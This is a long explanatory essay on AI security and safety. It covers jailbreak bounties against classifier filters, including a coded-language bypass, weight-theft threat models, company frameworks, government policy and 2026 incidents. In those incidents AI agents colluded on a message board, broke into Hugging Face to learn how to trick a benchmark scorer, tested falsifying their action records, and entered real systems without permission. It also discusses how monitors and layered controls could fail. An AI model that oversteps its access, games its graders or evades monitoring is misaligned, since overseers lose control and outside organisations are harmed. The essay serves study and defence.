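| Extra refusals | Many more than in later versions | 0.38 percentage points of customer traffic |
| Extra computing for each answer | Not the aim of the test | 23.7% |

For every million customer requests, the second version would refuse about 3,800 more. Answers that had cost $1,000 to compute would cost $1,237. These increases are modest given that the success rate of attacks fell from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. But people spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not this version, so the paper alone does not show that one system could both resist prolonged human attack and keep these increases small.

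In February 2025 Anthropic put a model online for a week, protected by one filter on users' requests and another on its answers, and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By the company's account, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000. Some participants had the model write in coded language, which the answer filter could not easily read, although Anthropic had trained the request filter to block requests to set up coded communication.

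The filters made a universal jailbreak hard to find, but not impossible. This was a large improvement over 2023, when Wei and colleagues found that simple published tricks worked on nearly every request they tested on GPT-4 and Claude.

### Later filters and automated attackers

Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) described the next generation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An "exchange classifier" judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it can catch code words that look innocent on their own. To save computation, a light filter checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier filter. If the light filter uses 1 unit of computation per exchange and passes on 5 per cent of exchanges to a filter that uses 20, the average is 2 units instead of 20. Cunningham and colleagues also used probes, small programs that check the numbers inside Claude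 for signs of danger. FAR AI and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States helped to attack various versions.

Anthropic kept running bounties, but it doubted that they could imitate a government with a large team of attackers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. In October it announced that an automated system had done so. It had compared the system with bounties that ran from April to September, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

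Tramèr and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate such testing, but language models could by then do some of the reasoning it required. However, Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself and had not yet published the details. The result also implies that filters in commercial use still had weaknesses, and that an attacker with a similar system might find them just as fast.

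### The charge of security theatre

By 2023 red teaming was a standard part of what companies and politicians said about AI safety. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed recent exercises and the research literature and found significant questions about what "red teaming" meant.

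Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might be using red teaming effectively behind closed doors. But they said that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk came close to "security theater", a phrase Schneier had popularized for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They offered a bank of questions to guide future red-teaming exercises.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* made a related criticism a year later. It described red teaming as thinking critically about whether a whole solution suits a problem, and argued that AI companies had reduced it to looking for technical flaws in models. A team might spend months on jailbreaks, for example, and never ask whether a hospital should use a chatbot to answer a particular kind of question.

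In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming. Its testers tried to imitate real attacks on complete products and used a shared scheme for describing who might attack and how. The paper set out eight lessons, one of which was that the work of securing an AI system is never finished. Testing complete products is a good reply to the complaint about testing models in isolation, but the paper describes only one company's practice.

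Anthropic's work on its filters answers more of the criticism, because Sharma and colleagues stated who attacked the filters, for how long, for what reward and what counted as success. Readers can see what the test covered and what it left out, but they still have to rely on the company for the results. Testing filters against weapons questions, however carefully, also doesn't show whether Claude would sabotage its developer's research.

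### Security requirements in company frameworks

Companies also had to decide how much protection a model needed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. These policies name capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it would then need. A model's weights should be harder to steal if a thief could do more with them.

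OpenAI published the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It scored a model's risk before and after the company added safeguards. OpenAI used the second score to decide whether it could release the model, and the first to decide how well it had to guard it. If a model was "high" risk without safeguards and "medium" with them, OpenAI could release it but still had to give it stronger protection against theft, since a thief might remove the safeguards.

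The table gives the versions in use in the second half of 2026.

| Company | Document | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 3.4, from 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework* | 2, from 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework* | 3.1, from 17 April 2026 |

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the lowest threshold is a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model guard against opportunistic theft. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, or automate the work of top research teams, it recommends roughly "SL4" security, a level on the research organization RAND's scale that is intended to stop most attacks by capable states.

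For AI at the level of automated research, Anthropic also recommends controls on insiders, including the chief executive. The company's threat model was narrower a year earlier. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard, ASL-3, was supposed to stop.

The policy treats AI systems as possible intruders too. It recommends limiting what they can access, reviewing the code they write and monitoring them. Once AI does much of the research on its own safety, Anthropic wants analysts to consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence. Bostrom raised the same worry in 2014 with his idea of the "treacherous turn".

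OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in three areas, one of which is biology and chemistry. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, explains that a "High" rating for biology and chemistry requires security controls and, before release, safeguards against misuse. Only a rating for cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment. The post also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a "Critical" rating. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was still preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company gave a model a "Critical" rating for the first time that September, in cybersecurity.

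Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also centres on capability levels that call for extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) had said that it applied some protections before a model reached those levels, which makes sense if tests can miss some of a model's capabilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, welcomed a stricter security standard and new, lower capability levels to track, but objected mainly that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

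### From commitments to plans

A requirement protects people only if the company keeps to it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The third version, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic planned to do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

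Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It did promise that if it had a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development for as long as it needed to contain the risk. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

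In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He approved of its attention to insiders but pointed out that Anthropic could change the contents at any time, so readers had to trust the company. He added that if the industry-wide list was what safety required, a company that did less would be doing too little by its own account.

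### What MIRI had asked for

Yudkowsky had written his own list of requirements for AGI projects in November 2017, the same month as his dialogues on the security mindset. MIRI published it on LessWrong in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a week before *AGI Ruin*. The requirements were trustworthy leaders, the ability to keep research secret, strong security against theft, a commitment to the common good, enough resources to stay ahead, and what he called an alignment mindset. He graded each from "token" to "excellent".

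AI companies moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's standards for preventing theft. His "adequate" grade required that a major government could not quietly steal the project's work without unusual effort. Staff would undergo screening like that for a government security clearance, and the AI would run in a guarded room cut off from outside networks. By 2025 Anthropic had an in-house security team and was sweeping its offices for hidden listening devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. In November 2026 the company delayed training its next model, partly to protect the weights better, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

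Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade also required a two-year lead over everyone else, which would give a project time to be careful. Anthropic's policy also links caution to having a lead. But Yudkowsky considered a project without the lead inadequate, whereas Anthropic keeps going and tries to reduce the risk along the way.

The greatest difference is over the alignment mindset. Yudkowsky wanted a technical lead with a full security mindset, the ability to invent new protections, and almost unlimited influence inside the organization. The project would write down the assumptions its safety depended on and keep checking them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough. Its regular Risk Reports have to describe threats, evidence and protections, similar to the written safety argument that Yudkowsky's security expert asked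 for. But having the officer and the reports does not guarantee that anyone involved has the skill Yudkowsky described, and he warned that people without it could not reliably recognize it in others.

The companies clearly adopted the techniques of computer security and, where the attacker is a user or a thief, much of its reasoning. Anthropic chose the threat model for its filters by asking what a real attacker would need, paid outsiders to look for flaws, and prepared for the filters to fail. It also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and has several ways to respond quickly when one appears.

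The security mindset had less influence on whether to build a more capable model. Yudkowsky wanted developers to presume that a design was unsafe until they had a sound argument for its safety. Anthropic's policy allows the company to go ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and an independent trust must approve the decision.

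## From AI safety to AI security in government policy

In 2023, governments began asking AI companies to protect their models from theft. Researchers had already been arguing for such protection for several years. They meant security literally, as protecting computers from attackers, whereas MIRI had mostly used it as an analogy for designing a safe AI.

### Malicious use and stolen models, 2018 to 2023

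In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered how people might use AI to harm others within about five years. They distinguished this from AI safety, which they took to be about unintended harm. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford attended by experts on AI safety, computer security, drones and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors included Amodei and Steinhardt, who had written about accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* two years earlier.

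Brundage and colleagues expected AI to remove the trade-off between the number of attacks and their quality. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes a deceptive message tailored to one victim. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 messages would take more than 3,300 hours, so a criminal who wants to reach many people has to send something cruder. A program that writes a tailored message every second would finish in under three hours. Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI researchers copy suitable practices from computer security, including red teaming and private reporting of flaws, and think about possible misuse before publishing their work.

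*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) left out the danger that competing developers might neglect safety in a race, although it called this danger real and urgent. A year later, Zabel and Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, connected the danger with theft in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). Their main argument is that hackers, including those working for governments, will try to steal advanced AI. Muehlhauser had brought Schneier's phrase "security mindset" to MIRI's blog in a 2013 essay, and a footnote to the 2019 post cites that essay and Yudkowsky's dialogues.

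Zabel and Muehlhauser feared that a thief might use a stolen AI maliciously or carelessly, and that the threat of theft might make honest developers hurry. A company two years ahead of its rivals has time for six months of safety tests. If a rival steals the model on the first day of testing, the lead is gone, and the company may cut the tests short.

Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success. A reader who had hired security consultants found this puzzling, since anyone willing to pay could get advice on protecting an ordinary server. The reply was that it was hard to find people who could work out new threat models, possibly involving attacks by states. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that organizations working on catastrophic risks could already employ between 3 and 15 such people, and would probably want more than 25 within ten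 years. One reader took a six-month placement as a security engineer at Google because of the post. In April 2023 the career advice charity 80,000 Hours added information security to its list of priority careers, and explained the decision in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023).

### How someone might steal a model

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) studied the problem through interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report focused on the weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who had the weights and knew the model's design could therefore process at least 200 million tokens for $1,000.

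RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories. An attacker may exploit a software flaw, steal a password, or weaken the system that checks passwords. She may find a less well-protected copy of the model's weights, or use its answers to train an imitation. She may also eavesdrop on an isolated network, break into the building, tamper with a supplier's product, or bribe an employee. Attackers had already used most of these methods against other targets. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a device.

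Strong protection in one category does not make up for weakness in another. If an attacker has nine independent ways in, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, her chance of getting in is about 61 per cent. If the company closes one of the nine, that falls only to about 57 per cent.

RAND also proposed five security levels, each designed to withstand a stronger attacker than the level below. A company at any level should also have the protections of all the lower levels.

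| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | More than a password to log in; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices; outside testers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
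| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use; eight independent layers |

At SL2, RAND recommends that managers promote a "security mindset". MIRI had applied the phrase to alignment research, but RAND uses it in its original sense and lists it with strong passwords and the careful disposal of printed documents.

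The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 protections would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. Some thought such limits very useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. For example, if the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is 10 kilobytes a second, copying them would take more than three years. But a company that sends text to 10,000 customers at once, at 80 bytes a second each, needs a limit of 800 kilobytes a second. A thief who could use that full rate would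 have the weights in about two weeks.

RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. The companies do not publish this information, so the estimate is an informed guess.

Even when the weights are protected, attackers can steal other things, including research ideas. In 2013 Muehlhauser wondered whether researchers would need to keep their ideas about AI secret. RAND's later study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways of stealing such ideas, and points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings for running models in which some connections carry data in only one direction.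 RAND thought existing technology was good enough to build them, but their limited connections and fixed software would suit national security work better than a public chatbot.

None of these measures stops a paying customer from misusing a model, and they are pointless once a developer has published the weights.

### Promises to protect the weights

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) grouped these under the principles of safety, security and trust. The companies promised to test their models' security and to treat model weights as "core intellectual property", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). In September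 the White House announced that eight more companies had joined, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* objected that the commitments did not explain how the results of red teaming should affect a decision to release a model. A company could find a dangerous flaw, release the model anyway, and still have done the testing it promised.

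Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies made a similar promise to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text, in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, commits them to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Because the promise covers only unreleased weights, companies remain free to publish theirs. It also sets no minimum investment, so a company could spend very little and still claim to have kept it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop said that the commitments felt like "empty promises" and that AI companies should talk to computer security experts.

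Governments at the Seoul summit were still worried about what an AI might do even without an attacker. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) reported that countries recognized the severe risks of a model that could "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself.

The European Union (EU) went further and made security a legal duty. Its AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment they run on. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. A draft of its chapter on safety and security had used RAND's security level SL3 as a minimum. Developers who follow the final chapter state which attackers their protections should stop, which must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, as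 well as insiders.

The chapter also covers threats from the model itself. Developers must guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company or sabotaging the company's work, and must assess the risk that people will lose control of a model. European officials had therefore come to treat AI both as property to protect and as a possible intruder.

### New names for two institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI in making weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team at the institute would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse,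 but the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias. An AI can do a great deal of harm without aiding crime, for example by wrongly rejecting thousands of benefit claims.

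Other critics suspected that Britain wanted to please the new US administration. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain and the US had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. The timing makes this explanation plausible, but the British government did not give it as a reason.

The institute kept studying AI systems that might act against people's wishes. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for alignment research. The change of name narrowed the institute's work on social harms much more than its work on misaligned AI.

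On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models. It would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules he considered a burden on American companies.

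The center soon turned to foreign systems, which were part of its remit. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Researchers had used such tests to find out whether safety training worked, and the US government now also used them to compare American models with a rival country's.

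### A misbehaving model without an attacker

Meanwhile, researchers were trying to agree on what "safety" and "security" meant. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) defines safety as preventing a system from harming the world, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. It notes that these definitions were compatible with the ones the UK institute used at the time. Lin and colleagues, as described earlier, distinguish the two by whether somebody intends the harm.

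Qi and colleagues thought that unclear terms could leave important work undone. For example, US rules already required medical device makers to manage risks to patients, but in 2014 the regulator had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered hackers. A US government programme that funded research on safe learning systems expressly excluded work on defending them against adversaries.

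Translation makes the problem worse, because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues noted that American officials had to distinguish the two carefully when discussing nuclear weapons with other countries. They could often share methods of preventing accidents, but explaining how they kept intruders out might have revealed weaknesses in their own defences. A treaty on "AI safety" could run into the same difficulty if its signatories understood the phrase differently.

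Both definitions work well for a flood or a burglar, but are harder to apply to an AI agent that breaks rules on its own initiative. Suppose a developer asks an agent to finish a long calculation by evening. Although nobody has attacked the agent or told it to break in, it finds a password in an old file, uses it to enter another company's computer, and runs the calculation there.

For the developer, this is a safety failure under either definition, because the agent has harmed somebody outside and nobody intended the harm. Qi and colleagues explicitly place "uncontrolled rogue AIs" under safety, and Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives there too.

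The owner of the other computer would call the break-in a security breach. Lin and colleagues say that a security problem involves something valuable, a weakness and an intentional adversary. The computer is valuable and the exposed password is a weakness, but all their examples of adversaries are people or human organizations. If an agent cannot be an adversary, the break-in is not a security problem by this definition, even though the owner would respond as they would to any other, by changing the password and checking what the intruder had done.

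The case is harder still if the agent copies its own weights to the other computer. The developer has lost the asset that RAND wanted to protect, and the defences that might have prevented this are limits on access and data flow. Yet under the rule of intent this is still a safety failure, because no person tried to steal anything.

In Lin and colleagues' example, noise changes Alice's message to Bob by accident, while Eve changes it on purpose. An agent that chooses its own way of reaching a goal fits neither description well. It may not mean any harm, as Eve does, but it may try another route when a safeguard blocks the first, which noise cannot do. For choosing defences, whether the system can search for a way around them matters more than whether it is malicious. Yudkowsky's security expert had made the same point about optimization in 2017.

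Both groups of researchers want safety and security specialists to work together, so neither would ignore such an agent. But a government might make one office responsible for attackers and another for accidents, and leave the agent to whichever office happens to notice it. The British institute avoided this by continuing to study both attackers and accidents under its new name. In 2026 it reported on incidents involving AI agents.

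### Powers to check, 2026

By 2026 governments differed most clearly in what they could do if a company broke its promises. On 2 August that year the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information, including details of how the developer protects its model weights. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain and the US federal government still relied mainly on developers' voluntary cooperation.

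## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents

Before the European Commission gained its new powers in August 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of several organizations that nobody had asked them to attack. People who wrote about AI as a possible intruder had relied on thought experiments and games such as Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, but now they had real cases to argue about.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

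On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a flaw. The agent must use the flaw to obtain a "flag", text that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone in a sandbox. It mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks.

That evening an agent with an impossible task set up a message board for the others. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents gained control of some of its servers on 11 July. By the next morning many of their runs had ended, and the attack was fading.

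These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove confidential information from their report. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how much damage the agents had done. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using such message boards during training since May.

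OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within about four hours the agents had found a cheat that produced the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the flag.

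The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small tests of whether they could do so. But the agents aimed these tests at the scorer and showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. The evidence about their motives is therefore fairly good, though it covers less than a week.

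The message board also made a rare failure common. Suppose one agent in 10,000 will look for a way to cheat by breaking out of its test. A company that runs 20,000 isolated agents can expect two such cases. If those two can write to the others, the number of cases also depends on how persuasive they are. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack. Christiano had warned in 2016 that an argument that persuades one copy of an AI will probably persuade the others.

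### Claude models on the real internet

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organizations' computer systems without permission during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that the incidents were tied to testing by the security firm Irregular and that Meta had reported similar ones.

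On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. According to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, it had tested both companies' models, and agents had invented online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies.

| Models | Internet access during the test | Whom the models reached |
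|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Blocked, in theory | Hugging Face |
| Claude models in a testing firm's environment | Open by mistake | Three organizations |
| Claude Mythos 5 at the UK institute | Open on purpose | People and companies online |

Testers deliberately ran Claude without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's public models have filters that block work such as writing malicious software, and these would have kept the testers from learning what the models could do. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how an ordinary customer's Claude would behave. They do show that a company needs its strongest containment while it tests for dangerous abilities, because it has removed other protections.

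### Evidence for two explanations

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed its incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to two alignment problems.

The evidence for a security failure is that Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the correct configuration of the test environment. When somebody got the configuration wrong, nothing else stopped the models, so they did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it had generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

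Anthropic called the first alignment problem motivated reasoning. The models saw signs that they were on the real internet, but may have interpreted them in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. It called the second recklessness, because the models were willing to do harm on the real internet to complete a narrow task.

This evidence is hard to interpret because the models had been told they were in a simulation and may have mistaken real systems for part of it. In one incident, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic had not yet established how far the models understood that they were online, or whether they knowingly ignored signs that they were. It planned to rerun the models with small changes to the environment and to examine their internal workings.

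The other cases are harder to explain as misunderstandings. The UK institute had connected its model to the internet on purpose. OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. They were also searching for flaws in the system that evaluated them. This weakens Pope's 2023 claim that alignment lacks an attacker, at least once training has produced agents like these.

Anthropic suspected that training was part of the cause. It trains its models on many practice tasks, and a badly designed task may reward cheating. To see the effect of such tasks, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward, and give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training,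 and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly.

The experiment suggests that rewarding cheating can produce agents that will do harm to complete a task, but it does not show that this caused the July incidents. All 80 tasks in the experiment were open to cheating, whereas a review that spring had flagged over 10 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's ordinary training, some for other faults. Another language model also simulated the results of every action, so nobody knows whether the model being tested would have done the same on real computers. Anthropic thinks its efforts to remove flawed tasks are a major reason that its public models behave better, which may be true but is also a convenient conclusion for the company.

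The security and alignment explanations are compatible. A properly sealed environment would probably have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July, even with reckless models. More careful models would probably have prevented them too, by stopping when they noticed the open connection. The British test used the live internet, so sealing the environment was not an option there.

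### Changes at the companies

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI had not previously monitored every run in which a model used tools, but it now required monitoring for all tool-using training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack.

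Under the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Together, these limits allowed an hour, compared with the nearly three days between the first message on the board and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covered.

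Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks and outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability. It then built a filter that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before each test that the sandbox was sealed and the task was solvable, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Unlike the second wording, the first still forbids access if the sandbox turns out to have a connection.

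OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, a month after announcing stronger sandbox isolation, when a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The company later built a "Control Room" that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

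Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The company hoped these documents would eventually become safety cases, which are detailed arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. Airlines and nuclear plants already use safety cases, which resemble the written safety argument that Yudkowsky wanted in 2017. But OpenAI called a safety case an "aspirational north star" and admitted that AI would be harder to analyse than an aircraft.

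### Four layers or one main defence

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four layers of protection. Alignment should make a model less likely to attempt something harmful, and sandboxing should limit what it can reach if it tries. Blocking safeguards should stop particular actions, and monitoring should alert staff to whatever gets through.

According to IT之家, OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had shown that it could not rely on sandboxing alone to contain a capable model. A sandbox is software and may have flaws that its makers do not know about. OpenAI now keeps models in advanced training off the live internet, but its employees use finished models with access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, and a model without any of these would be of little use to them. For this work, OpenAI relies more on alignment, limits built into the surrounding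 systems, and monitoring.

Yudkowsky's security expert had preferred one main defence that ought to work by itself, with other layers as a backup. How much protection OpenAI's four layers give depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, and each misses one attempt in 20, only one attempt in 160,000 will get past all of them. But if a model that escapes its sandbox can also switch off the blocking safeguards and the monitors, those three layers amount to one, and the figure rises to one in 400.

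Anthropic had depended on only one layer, but that layer was a configuration that an employee or contractor could easily get wrong, which is not the kind of main defence Yudkowsky had in mind. His choice was an AI that does not want to hurt people, and no company could show that it had built one. Without such an AI, it made sense to use several imperfect layers, provided that a failure in one did not disable the others. Researchers working on "AI control" go further and design safeguards that should hold even if the model is trying to defeat them.

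### Safety researchers and security specialists disagree

*AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026), an article in *TIME*, described people who worry about misaligned AI clashing with cybersecurity professionals over how to control AI and who should decide whether it is safe, even though the incidents could have united them.

A month earlier, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) had described the same division. AI safety researchers mostly saw an alignment crisis that they expected to get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning, while security practitioners mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions.

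Kapoor and Narayanan tried to find a middle position. They agreed with the security practitioners that OpenAI had protected its systems poorly, and argued that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they did not think these methods would be enough for more capable agents. They wanted companies to spend more on new ones, which they thought would do more good than spending more on alignment research. They also wanted the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

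OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every run, which supports their criticism of the company. It is less certain whether known methods would have stopped the attack, because the independent investigators did not examine the safeguards. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

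Kapoor and Narayanan had long argued that AI would change society gradually, like other technologies. After the intrusions, they conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. But they thought the incidents supported their expectation that misbehaviour would become visible while agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm.

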